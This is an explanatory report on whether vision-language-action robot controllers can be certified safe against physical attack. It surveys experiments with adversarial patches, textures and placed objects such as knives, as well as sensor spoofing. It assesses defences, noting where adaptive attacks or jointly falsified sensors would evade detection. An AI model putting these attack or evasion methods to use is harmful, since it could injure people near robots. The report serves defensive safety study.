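# Can the safety of learned robot controllers be certified against physical attack? The evidence and the assurance methods

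## Learned robot controllers and what a safety guarantee says

A robot controller, nearly always software, turns sensor readings into commands for motors and brakes. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote controllers by hand, starting from equations for how the machine moves. A learned controller, or policy, is a neural network trained on recordings of people operating the robot or through trial and error. Learned controllers can handle objects, rooms and instructions that no engineer planned for, so nobody can list in advance everything they will do.

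A physical attack is a deliberate change to a robot's surroundings, or to the signals reaching its sensors, by someone who has not broken into its software. One example is a printed pattern placed in view of the camera. Whether anyone can guarantee safety against such an attack depends heavily on what the guarantee covers, and the people who build, test and license robots use "guarantee" to mean quite different things.

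### The closed loop

A robot works in a closed loop, in which its actions change what it senses next. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) describe the steps of this loop in *Physical AI*. Sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller computes commands, actuators carry them out, and the next measurements give evidence of what happened.

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write the physics of the loop as

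xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

where k counts time steps. The state x holds the physical quantities that matter, such as positions and speeds. The action u is the command. The disturbance w is any push that the controller did not order, such as a gust of wind, and the dynamics f give the next state. In their formulation the policy π computes the action from the state, u = π(x), because their review assumes that the robot can measure its state (perhaps with noise) and leaves perception aside. A robot that works from a camera needs an observation as well:

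yₖ = h(xₖ, sₖ), uₖ = π(yₖ)

The observation y is the image, which depends on the state and on the scene s. The scene consists of the lighting, the textures, and anything somebody has put there. An attacker with a printed pattern changes the image by changing s.

The running example is a cart that rolls towards an obstacle at v = 2 m/s. It can brake at a = 2 m/s², so it needs v²/2a = 1 m to stop. Its state is the pair (d, v), the distance to the obstacle and the speed. Its action is how hard it brakes, and its observation is a camera image from which a neural network estimates d.

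Because the controller runs in a loop, the effect of an error depends on when it happens. If the network misjudges the distance in one image when the cart is 5 m away, it corrects the mistake with the next image and avoids a collision, but the same mistake at 1 m causes one. An error rate measured on a fixed set of photographs does not distinguish the two cases. Gao and colleagues add that the robot's surroundings keep changing while the computer works, so a correct decision can come too late, and that a failed action may leave the robot somewhere it cannot continue its original plan.

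### From a braking rule to a vision-language-action model

A hand-designed control law for the cart can be a single rule: brake fully whenever the distance reading is 1 m or less. If the readings are exact, the brakes work and there is no delay, anyone can check that the cart stops in time. Brunke and colleagues describe control theory as model-driven, meaning that it starts from a model of the dynamics and gives guarantees for known operating conditions. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, starts from data and adapts more easily to new situations, but lacks formal guarantees.

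These networks have grown very fast. Google's robot controller RT-1 has 35 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and takes in the last 15 camera images and a written instruction (*Open X-Embodiment*, 2023). Its successor, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. Google researchers built it by further training models that already handled images and text on robot data (*RT-2*, 2023). *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) reports that this data consisted of more than 130,000 demonstrations, which people produced over 17 months by steering 13 robots by remote control.

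RT-2 generates actions the way a chatbot generates words. In Lee's account, the model receives an instruction, such as moving a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, along with a new camera image. It then outputs eight numbers. Three set the gripper's position, three its rotation and one its opening; *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) lists the eighth as a command that ends the task. The arm moves a few inches, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats, perhaps dozens of times for one task.

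The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, ran on four AI chips outside the robot and issued only one to three commands a second (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). At one command a second, the cart would travel 2 m between decisions, twice its stopping distance. Speed still limits the biggest models. Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model from September 2026, can steer robot arms directly but pauses for seconds before each movement. Specialised models have also kept growing, reaching 552 billion parameters in *ScaleVLA* (2026).

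A VLA's size is only part of what makes its safety hard to guarantee. An engineer can point to the 1 m in the braking rule and justify it, but no parameter of a VLA can be justified that way. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) roughly compares a deep network to a tangle of if-then-else statements that no human would be likely to write. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) already called it a major challenge to model a network with thousands of parameters for use in a proof.

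### Verification, assurance and certification

Three words that sound alike name different activities.

Verification means showing that a system meets a stated requirement. Formal verification does this with mathematics. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes it as checking a specification in formal logic against a formal description of the system. The check applies to the description rather than the machine itself, which matters a great deal for robots. In the procedure Seshia and colleagues describe, a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a run in which the property fails. Some tools accompany a "yes" with a certificate, a mathematical object that somebody else can check.

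Assurance is broader. It is justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it can draw on proofs, tests, field records and safeguards that operate while the robot runs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that assurance has to cover the complete system. A strong benchmark score for one network does not establish that the robot around it behaves correctly, and a proved property of the network helps little until someone connects it to what the robot must do. The paper also argues against trying to prove properties of an entire foundation model (a large general-purpose network, such as the one inside a VLA), because such models are stochastic and open-ended and the dangers often lie in the interaction between parts of the system.

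Certification is a decision by an authority or accredited body that a product meets a standard or a law. A certificate in the mathematical sense is not a certification. A company with a valid proof about its cart may still lack permission to sell the cart, and an authority may approve a machine based on tests and design rules without any proof.

### The five parts of a guarantee

Seshia and colleagues' three inputs are the core of any guarantee. Wing relates them as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that in environment E, the system M satisfies property P. If someone may tamper with the robot, the guarantee also needs a threat model, which specifies what an attacker can alter, by how much and with what knowledge. Readers also need to know how strong the claim is. A complete guarantee for the cart could read as follows.

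- System: the cart, its camera, the distance-estimating network, a rule for when to brake, brakes that deliver 2 m/s², and no delay.
- Safety property: d ≥ 0 at all times. The cart may come to rest touching the obstacle but never drives into it.
- Environments: a level, dry floor with one stationary obstacle; the cart starts at least 3 m away and never exceeds 2 m/s.
- Threat model: an attacker can shift the distance estimate by up to 0.5 m in either direction at every moment, by changing what the camera films. The attacker knows the controller completely but cannot touch the brakes or the software.
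- Strength: the property holds in every case that the other four parts allow.

A safety guarantee covers only the conditions assumed in its proof. For example, a proof that a controller is safe on a dry floor doesn't show that it is safe on a wet one.

At d = 0.5 m and 2 m/s, the cart has hit nothing, so the property still holds, but a collision is already unavoidable. To account for such states, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes the constraint set, the states that break no rule now, from a safe set, the states from which the system will continue to break no rule. For the cart, the constraint set is d ≥ 0, and the largest safe set is d ≥ v²/2a. Proofs and safeguards have to use the safe set.

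Many things people want from a robot cannot be specified this way. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines physical safety as avoiding an unsafe set of physical states, and credits the clarity of that definition for decades of progress. It contrasts this with semantic safety, such as not serving peanuts to somebody with an allergy or not leaving a blanket on a heater. Nobody knows how to write down a state space that captures all such cases. Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the behaviour of the whole machine and leaving the network's inner task unspecified. A formula can require the machine to keep a minimum distance from every object, but there is no agreed formula for recognising pedestrians correctly.

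The set of environments is also hard to specify. Seshia and colleagues warn that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to name all the variables a model should contain. If the set is made very large to be safe, the verifier reports failures that could never happen. Wing similarly argues that a learned network is meant to work on data that real-world phenomena produce, so a proof need not cover all conceivable data. Someone therefore has to choose what the proof covers, and the proof cannot establish that the choice was right.

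### How strong the claim can be

Write F for the event that the robot violates its safety property during a run. Guarantees come in three strengths.

A universal claim covers every case in a set:

for all x₀ ∈ X₀, all e ∈ E and all α ∈ A, F does not occur.

X₀ contains the permitted starting states, E the environments and A the attacks that the threat model allows. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) aims for this kind of guarantee, with controls that keep the state in the safe set throughout, despite the worst admissible disturbance. One exception within the sets refutes the claim, which does not cover cases outside them.

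A statistical claim allows some failures:

Pr[ Pr(F) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability concerns the next run, in which the robot fails with probability at most ε. The outer probability concerns the evidence for that bound. Because ε is estimated from a limited number of trials, an unusually lucky batch could make it too low, and δ limits the chance of this. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the claim is that the robot's chance of failure is at most one in a thousand per run, with 95 per cent confidence. A designer who assumes the probabilities instead of estimating them from trials doesn't need δ, and *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) states its goal using only an allowed failure probability ε.

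Brunke and colleagues define their probabilistic level of safety for each constraint at each time step, so the chance of a violation over a whole run can be much larger than the chance at any one step. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes building AI systems around quantitative guarantees, considers a related case in which a property is proved in a model of the world, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Over n steps, the property then holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and ten steps a second, this lower bound falls to 37 per cent after 100 seconds.

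An argued claim has the form

B₁, …, Bₙ ⇝ G

where the B's are pieces of evidence and stated assumptions, G is the claim that the robot is safe enough for a given use, and the arrow means "give good reason to accept", which is weaker than logical proof. A structured argument of this kind is a safety case. Sinha and colleagues expect the safety case for a general-purpose robot to rely heavily on evaluation, much of it in simulation, because trying out dangerous situations with a real robot is itself dangerous. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* regards evaluations as insufficient for safety-critical uses and wants a proof or a quantitative bound. The disagreement is partly about what is feasible: a proof needs a formal property, and for peanuts and blankets there isn't one yet.

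Brunke and colleagues also include a weaker level, at which the design only encourages a robot to respect its constraints, for example by penalising violations during training. This may well improve behaviour, but it sets no limit on failures that an outsider could check.

### Disturbances, faults and attackers

Different kinds of robot failure call for different mathematics. One cause of failure is a natural disturbance, a force or error that comes with ordinary operation. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes one on a real automated truck. The controller consistently failed to keep the truck within its safety limits because the truck's actual acceleration differed from the commanded one. The researchers doubted that they could derive a useful bound on the difference from a model, so they measured it and used a value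 of 4.5 m/s². On the cart, brakes that deliver 1.6 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² would increase the stopping distance from 1 m to 1.25 m.

A random fault is a breakdown, such as a range sensor that freezes. Engineers handle these faults by estimating how often they occur and adding spares. If two sensors fail independently, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 100 million.

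An attacker undermines both the assumption that sensors fail independently and the use of averaging to reduce error. One person can deceive two sensors at the same moment, so their failures are no longer independent. If the cart's distance estimates have independent random errors of typically 0.5 m, averaging 25 of them cuts the error to about 0.1 m, but if an attacker shifts every estimate by 0.5 m in the same direction, the average is still off by 0.5 m. A failure rate from ordinary trials may be of very little use for predicting failures under attack, because the attacker looks for the rare case that causes a failure and then repeats it.

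An attacker who can find out more about the system can choose a worse case. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond its outputs. NIST considers black-box attacks more practical, and justifies white-box analysis, including adaptive attacks that take the defences into account, as a test against the worst case. The attacker goals it lists also include loss of availability, which the cart's safety property does not cover. Someone who makes every obstacle appear half a metre closer causes the cart to stop early but harms nobody.

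Control theorists can treat natural disturbances and attacks the same way. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) formulates safety as a game in which the controller tries to maximize the smallest safety margin over the whole run, while an opponent picks the most harmful disturbance from a permitted set. If the controller can keep that margin positive, the robot is safe whether the disturbance comes from the weather or from an attacker. Engineers can define the permitted set for weather by measuring it for a while and adding a reserve. But an attacker may do something nobody has measured, so the permitted set for attacks has to be based on what the attacker can physically reach and change.

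Under the cart's threat model, the rule "brake when the reading is 1 m or less" fails. If the attacker adds 0.5 m to every reading, the cart brakes at a true distance of 0.5 m and hits the obstacle at about 1.4 m/s. Braking at a reading of 1.5 m fixes this, because a shift of at most 0.5 m still leaves at least the 1 m that the cart needs to stop. However, the cart then stops half a metre short of the obstacle when nobody is attacking it. The new rule satisfies the universal claim only if an attacker can't shift the readings from this camera and network by more than 0.5 m. Only experiments with real cameras and real tampering can establish that limit.

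## Experiments that attack robots physically

Experiments can test whether an attacker can shift the cart's distance estimate by more than 0.5 m, but they bound the shift from one side only. Write Δ* for the largest shift that any attack allowed by the threat model can cause. A team that tries n attacks and measures the shifts Δ₁, …, Δₙ learns that

max(Δ₁, …, Δₙ) ≤ Δ*

whereas the proof needs an upper bound, Δ* ≤ 0.5 m. One printed pattern that shifts the estimate by 0.8 m refutes the universal claim. A thousand patterns that shift it by less than 0.5 m don't prove the claim, because the next pattern may do better. Attack experiments can therefore show that a failure exists, but not that none remains.

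The experiments of 2026 leave little doubt that robot arms controlled by VLAs can fail. It is much less clear how dangerous those failures are, because most of the experiments measured task completion rather than damage.

### What an attacker can alter

Physical attacks act on the closed loop at different points. In the notation used for the cart, s is the scene, x the state, y the observation, w the disturbance and f the dynamics.

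| What the attacker alters | Where it enters the loop | Typical effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A printed patch in view of the camera | s | The arm misses its target, wanders or freezes |
| The texture or shape of an object | s, and for shape also f | The robot fails to grasp the object or drops it |
| The arrangement of ordinary objects | x and s | The robot picks up or strikes something it should avoid |
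| Text that the robot reads | s, or the instruction | The robot follows the attacker's words |
| The signal reaching a lidar, gyroscope or satellite receiver | y | The robot misjudges obstacles, its own tilt or its position |
| Pushes and terrain | w and f | A walking robot stumbles or falls |

Patches, adversarial textures and false signals all mislead the controller about the world. When a knife is left on top of a cup, the camera image is accurate, but the robot may still pick up the knife. A defence that looks for corrupted images would not detect this problem.

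### Printed patches

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern designed to make a network fail when the pattern appears in a camera image. Earlier patch attacks on VLAs assumed that the attacker knew the robot's whole run in advance. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. Their attacker watches only the start of a run and then must choose a single patch for the rest of it. The attacker can query the model and read some of its internal values, but cannot change its parameters or send commands to the arm.

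The team tested the attack on a real arm controlled by OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, using an overhead camera and an 18 cm square patch mounted in the workspace. Without the patch, the arm put a bottle into a pot in 72 per cent of 50 trials and moved a toy tiger from one bowl to another in 58 per cent of 50 trials. With the patch in view, success fell to 12 per cent on the bottle task and 8 per cent on the tiger task.

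The drops are too large to be due to chance, but the printed pattern may not be their only cause. Any unfamiliar object in view can disturb a VLA, and the hardware trials compared the attack only with an empty workspace, not with a harmless patch of the same size.

*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of random and optimised patches in LIBERO, the simulator most of these studies use, which has four groups of tabletop tasks. Averaged over the four groups, OpenVLA failed 23 per cent of the time with no patch, 50 per cent with a random pattern and 100 per cent with an optimised one. About a third of the added failures therefore came from the presence of a patch, whatever its pattern. For π0, a stronger VLA, the failure rates were 14, 19 and 63 per cent, so optimising the pattern accounted for about 90 per cent of the added failures.

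An attacker may not need to see inside the model. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) present DURA, an attack whose patches look like ordinary pictures. In its black-box form, the attacker sees only the actions that the model outputs. DURA's best-known result is a 79.3 per cent success rate with "physical" patches. The team called them physical because they made them using a model trained on recordings of real robots, but the test runs took place in LIBERO, a simulation benchmark. OpenVLA also failed in 39.5 per cent of runs with a harmless patch and 23.5 per cent with no patch, so the adversarial pattern itself accounts for about 40 percentage points of the 79.3 per cent.

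By default, this black-box attack uses about 200,000 queries to produce one patch. An attacker with a copy of the model can easily run that many, but one who can only query a company's robot from outside would probably struggle to.

Han and colleagues also tried DURA on a real arm whose task was to put a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the printed patch came into view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. The test demonstrates control over one task on one machine, but provides little evidence of how often the attack would work elsewhere.

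### Textures and objects

A flat patch loses much of its effect when the camera angle changes. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead alter the surface of the object the robot is supposed to handle, but not its shape. They tested four VLAs in LIBERO and found the following average failure rates, in per cent.

| Model | Unaltered object | Random noise on the object | Adversarial texture |
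| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 24.1 | 31.1 | 88.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 6.5 | 76.0 |
| π0 | 4.6 | 10.7 | 71.8 |
| π0.5 | 2.8 | 7.4 | 69.3 |

The noise column is a good control because it shows that these models tolerate odd-looking objects fairly well and that the particular texture causes the failures. The table also suggests that reliability in ordinary use predicts little about reliability under attack. π0.5 almost never fails on unaltered objects but fails on more than two thirds of the attacked ones.

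The attacker in this experiment had full access to the model. Textures made for a different model worked less well. Those made for OpenVLA caused π0.5 to fail in 28 to 37 per cent of runs, depending on the task group, and those made for π0, which is more closely related to π0.5, caused it to fail in 49 to 58 per cent. In tests on a real arm with 3D-printed objects and 100 trials per task, the arm failed in about 67 per cent of trials with the textures, 41 to 51 per cent with ordinary flat patches, and 50 to 57 per cent with flat patches designed to keep working when the viewpoint changes.

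The attacker doesn't have to touch the target object either. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, place a patterned sphere about as wide as a tennis ball (3 cm in radius) somewhere in the workspace. The abstract reports that the sphere lowers success rates by "31.2%-39.9%", which are percentage points measured in a simulator against the same scene without the sphere. In uncluttered scenes, for example, π0's success rate fell from 75.1 to 36.4 per cent. In scenes with random lighting and clutter, it fell from 35.4 to 1.9 per cent.

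Over five tasks on a real two-armed robot, the sphere reduced the success rate of π0 from 60.2 to 28.4 per cent and that of RDT, another VLA, from 43.2 to 17.6 per cent. The reported comparisons don't include a plain sphere, so they don't show how much of the drop was due to the pattern and how much to an unexpected ball on the table. This omission matters because even a random patch disturbed OpenVLA considerably.

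### Failing a task and causing harm

In all the figures so far, an attack is successful if the robot doesn't finish its task. This is a poor measure of danger, because an arm can fail harmlessly by freezing next to a bread basket, or deliver the bread but knock a glass off the table on the way.

Task failure is some evidence about safety because it shows that an outsider can change how the robot moves. In simulation, Wang and colleagues' patch mostly turned the arm's commanded direction by 30 to 60 degrees as soon as it took effect. Whether such a turn causes harm depends on what is near the arm. An attacker who can choose the motion is more worrying than one who can only disrupt it. Chen and colleagues tested a targeted version of their textures, designed to redirect the gripper to a different place, and the models' outputs stayed close to the attacker's chosen actions.

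*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures unsafe events directly. The method adds one ordinary object to the scene, such as a knife or a cup, where the robot's hand is likely to go. It doesn't corrupt the instruction or the camera image, and the task remains possible. The team then adjusts the object's position over a few runs until the unsafe event occurs, without access to the model's internals.

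They define the unsafe events in advance as conditions that a program can check. Some are immediate, such as a collision. Others count only when an action has happened too many times, or when one event follows another. For the last kind, with a precursor φ₁ and a consequence φ₂, the condition is

there are times t₁ < t₂ at which φ₁ holds at t₁ and φ₂ holds at t₂.

Across six vision-language-action models (VLAs) in simulation, the targeted unsafe event occurred in 64.9 to 95.5 per cent of runs. The rate was highest for π0.5, which also completed its task in 62.1 per cent of runs. At least 57.6 per cent of its runs were therefore both successful and unsafe, and a study that counted only task failures would have missed the problem in those runs.

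More capable models caused the unsafe event more often. OpenVLA-OFT completes 97.1 per cent of its ordinary tasks and the older OpenVLA completes 76.5 per cent, but the unsafe event occurred in 90.5 per cent of OpenVLA-OFT's runs and 64.9 per cent of OpenVLA's. A likely reason is that weaker models often fail before the robot reaches the knife. If so, some of their apparent safety will disappear as they improve.

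The team repeated the test on real arms running π0 and π0.5, using three simple tasks that the arms normally completed more than 90 per cent of the time. When they laid a knife on the target object or stood cups along the arm's path, the arms grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80 per cent of trials. Each task had ten trials, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the effect is large.

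A robot grasping a knife is only a proxy for an injury, but a much closer one than a robot failing to deliver a bottle. RedVLA also makes attacks harder to distinguish from accidents. Objects placed by its first stage, before any adjustment to a particular model, triggered the unsafe event in 39 to 57 per cent of single runs, and a careless person in a kitchen could create some of these scenes unintentionally.

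### Defences tested only by experiment

Cleaning up camera images before the model receives them does little to stop these attacks. When Wang and colleagues treated every image this way, their attack's average success rate in simulation fell from 81.0 per cent to 79.2 per cent with compression and 80.2 per cent with blurring. Chen and colleagues' textures kept failure rates near 87 per cent under four such treatments.

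*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* proposes a more specific defence, SARF, based on how patches affect attention. Attention is a set of computed weights that determine how much each part of the image influences a VLA's output. In the paper's experiments, a successful patch drew most of this weight to itself and away from the gripper and the target. SARF retrains only the part of the network that processes images. During training, a copy of the original network receives clean images while the network being retrained receives disturbed ones, and the training adjusts the retrained network's attention to match the copy's. SARF adds no computation while the robot runs.

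In tests on a real arm, with three tasks and 100 trials per condition, the undefended controller's average success rate fell from 72 per cent without an adversarial patch to 23 per cent with one. The SARF defence raised success under attack to 65 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for an earlier defence.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) uses information that a patch cannot alter, the readings from sensors in the robot's joints (proprioception). From the joint angles and the camera's known position, a program can calculate where the arm should appear in the image. The network's internal features also indicate where in the image the network has detected a robot. Many patches disturb these features, and some produce features resembling a second arm where there is only paper.

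The check divides the image into regions and computes

D = √( Σₖ πₖ rₖ² )

where πₖ is the share of robot-like features in region k, and rₖ is the distance from that region to the nearest one in which the arm should appear. If all the robot-like features lie where the arm is, D is zero. When D exceeds a threshold, the defence searches for the regions that contribute most to the mismatch and blocks them from influencing the network.

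In LIBERO, OpenVLA succeeded in at most 10 per cent of attacked runs without this defence and in 40 to 75 per cent with it, which is close to its normal performance. When it controlled a real arm to put a toy duck into a bowl, it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with a patch, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. The check flagged the attack in all 20 defended trials.

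Neither defence addresses scenes like the one with the knife, where the image is accurate and the network locates the arm correctly. For those, RedVLA trained a monitor on the internal features of π0 during safe and unsafe runs. The monitor halted the arm when the estimated risk rose too high. In simulation, it cut the rate of unsafe events from 90.9 to 31.4 per cent on tasks like those in its training data. On new tasks it cut the rate from 98.3 to 46.7 per cent, and ordinary success fell by 10 percentage points.

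### Attackers who know the defence

A defence stays fixed once it ships, and attackers can study it. Many robot developers start from public models, so attackers can develop and test their attacks on those same models. In Wang, Li and Xu's threat model, an attacker designs a patch on a public VLA and uses it against a privately retrained version that they have never accessed. A high success rate against earlier patches shows only how well a defence handles attacks designed without knowledge of it.

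Defences for other machine-learning systems have a discouraging record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 well-known defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one, and broke all of them fully or substantially. The paper criticises the usual practice of testing a defence against fixed attacks, or with a generic attack algorithm that isn't adapted to the defence.

Robotics already has a small example of a defence losing nearly all of its protection against a new attack. The earlier defence that reached 40.7 per cent on the real arm was originally presented alongside a particular patch attack. In the SARF study's simulations, OpenVLA failed in every run under that attack without the defence, and in 65.8 per cent of runs with it. Under the study's newer attack, which wasn't designed to defeat the defence, OpenVLA failed in 96.6 per cent of runs with the defence in place.

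Zhang and colleagues did better in testing SARF itself. In simulation they optimised a new patch against the defended network, which still failed in only 28.6 per cent of runs, compared with 23.5 per cent without a patch. This is a strong result, but the new patch was optimised for the same objective as the old one. That objective includes capturing attention, which SARF's training protects, so an attacker who has read the paper might try a different one. The real-arm trials were also easier than the simulated ones because the defended controller faced the same printed patch as the undefended one, so the 65 per cent figure is for an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

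Wang, Li and Xu tested the consistency check against a better-informed attack, though again only in simulation and on one group of tasks. The attack used the formula for D to minimise it while trying to disrupt the robot. Patches that kept D low were about as harmful as random noise, and those that still disrupted the robot could still be detected. Within this family of attacks, there seems to be a trade-off between causing harm and avoiding detection.

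The paper acknowledges that some attacks fall outside that family. An attack could change how the network registers the target object without changing its features for the arm, in which case D would stay small. According to the paper, such attacks need detailed knowledge of the task and would transfer poorly between tasks. This makes them less convenient, but someone who wants to sabotage one particular robot doesn't need the attack to transfer. The obvious next experiment would be to put adversarial textures on the handled object.

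An empirical defence becomes more credible as more people search more thoroughly for attacks that defeat it, much as a cipher does after years of failed attempts to break it. But this searching doesn't establish an upper bound on Δ*, which certified defences such as CertVLA try to prove.

### Words, pushes and false signals

The 2026 experiments concentrate on cameras and tabletop arms, but robots have other weak points, including the written instructions they receive. Wang, Han and colleagues cite a 2025 study that adapted text attacks on chatbots to make a VLA perform actions chosen by the attacker. Text in the robot's surroundings can also be used in an attack. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, showed that printed signs could misdirect a small robotic vehicle controlled by a model that processes both images and language. The signs don't need a strange pattern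 because the model responds to their words.

Walking robots are vulnerable to attacks on their balance. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich trained one neural network to find weaknesses in another that controlled a four-legged robot. The attacking network chose sequences of pushes, steering commands and small sensor errors. Controllers that had coped well with random disturbances failed to keep the robot upright under quite mild sequences, and the team confirmed weaknesses on a real robot. Random pushing had missed these weaknesses because they depended more on the order and timing of the disturbances than on their force.

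Attacks on sensor signals have a longer history, and the best-known ones predate VLAs:

- In 2012, a team from the University of Texas at Austin sent false satellite-navigation signals to a hovering drone. The drone's position estimate rose, so it descended towards the ground.
- In 2015, researchers at KAIST in South Korea used sound to disturb the gyroscope that measured a drone's rotation, and the drone crashed.
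- In 2019, a group including researchers at the University of Michigan used laser pulses to create false points in the data of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light. In simulation, driving software braked hard for an obstacle that did not exist.

These attacks would also work on many hand-designed controllers, since they corrupt the measurements that any controller depends on. According to Wang and colleagues, the 2026 study *Phantom Menace* also examined light projection and laser interference against VLAs.

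The consistency check assumes that the joint sensors are trustworthy. This is reasonable if the attacker has only a printed sheet of paper, but the older drone experiments show that an attacker can also reach sensors inside a robot. If an attacker could falsify the joint readings and the image together, so that both showed the arm in the same wrong place, D would be zero and the check would not detect the attack.

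## What theory proves impossible when sensors can lie

No check of a robot arm's camera image and joint readings can detect an attacker who makes both fit the same false position. Two theorems build on this fact to set limits on every assurance method. One gives the number of corrupted sensors that a robot can tolerate. The other gives how often a robot must make dangerous mistakes or needlessly refuse to act when a safe situation and a dangerous one produce similar readings. Neither depends on what the software does with the readings, so both apply to a VLA as much as to the cart's one-line braking rule.

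### Counting corrupted sensors

Secure state estimation is the task of working out a system's state when an attacker controls some of its sensors and nobody knows which ones. The basic theorem concerns linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ, yₜ = C xₜ + eₜ

Here t counts time steps, the matrices A, B and C hold known weights, and each entry of y is the reading of one sensor. The vector e is the attack. Its entries are zero for intact sensors and can be any numbers for corrupted ones. This covers malicious software, altered network messages and physical spoofing, the three routes that Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues list in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014). The cart is a linear system as long as it keeps rolling.

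The theorem assumes that the attacker corrupts at most k sensors, that the set of corrupted sensors does not change, and that the intact sensors have no noise. The attacker may know the system and its defences completely.

A system is observable if its readings over enough time steps fit only one state. One distance sensor makes the cart observable, because the change between two readings gives the speed. A speedometer alone does not, because the cart could be rolling at 2 m/s at any distance from the obstacle.

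If an attacker can corrupt up to k sensors, a program can always recover the system's exact state if and only if the system stays observable after losing any 2k sensors, a property called 2k-sparse observability. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) established when recovery is possible, and *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) gave the condition this simpler form.

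To see why the condition is enough, suppose that it holds but two different states, x and x′, both fit the readings, each with at most k sensors corrupted. Removing every sensor that would be corrupted in either case takes away at most 2k sensors, and the remaining readings fit both states. The system is then not observable from the remaining sensors, which contradicts the condition. So only one state fits, and a program can find it by trying every possible set of corrupted sensors.

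This condition can't be weakened. Suppose that, after setting aside some 2k sensors, the rest can't distinguish state x from state x′. Those 2k sensors can be split into a left group and a right group of k each. If the true state is x, the attacker makes the left group show what it would show in x′. If the true state is x′, the attacker makes the right group show what it would show in x. Either way, the left group's readings fit x′, the right group's fit x, and all the others fit both. The robot receives identical readings in the two cases, so no program can tell which state is real.

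Recovery is therefore impossible once the attacker controls half or more of the sensors, because removing twice that number leaves none. It can also be impossible when the attacker controls fewer than half. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems tolerate any number of corrupted sensors below half, but "almost all" refers to matrices picked at random, and robots aren't designed that way. For example, a cart with one distance sensor and four speedometers can't tolerate a single corrupted sensor, because only one of the five measures distance.

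### The cart with three sensors and with two

Suppose the cart is 1 m from the obstacle and moving at 2 m/s, so it has to brake now. The attacker controls one of its three distance sensors, which read 1 m, 1 m and 3 m. At least one of the two matching sensors is intact, so the distance is 1 m, and this would still be clear if the false reading were 300 m. A cart that relied on the average, 1.67 m, would keep rolling. The theorem's condition holds here because k = 1 and any single distance sensor is enough to make the cart observable.

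If one of the intact sensors is removed, the remaining two read 1 m and 3 m. The cart could be at either distance, and the sensor giving the other reading would be the corrupted one. Waiting doesn't help if the attacker keeps the false reading realistic. If the sensors read 0.8 m and 2.8 m a tenth of a second later, both sequences describe a cart approaching at 2 m/s.

The cart can still detect the attack because its sensor readings disagree. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) notes that detecting an attack on up to k sensors requires only that the system stay observable after losing any k sensors. Two distance sensors are enough to detect that one is corrupted, and a third is enough to correct the error. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) relates this to the codes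 that protect digital messages, where detecting an error also takes less redundancy than correcting it.

*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (Liu, 2025) argues that recovery is possible with more than half of the sensors corrupted, which appears to contradict the limit of one half. Under the weaker condition, Liu proves that the true state is on a finite list of candidates, but acknowledges that it can't be identified if it appears there only once. With more redundancy the true state appears several times, so Liu's method searches for repeated values. That works against an attacker who corrupts each sensor separately. But if three of five distance sensors all show 3 m and the two intact ones show 1 m, the false value repeats more often than the true one.

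### Noise, curved motion and moving attacks

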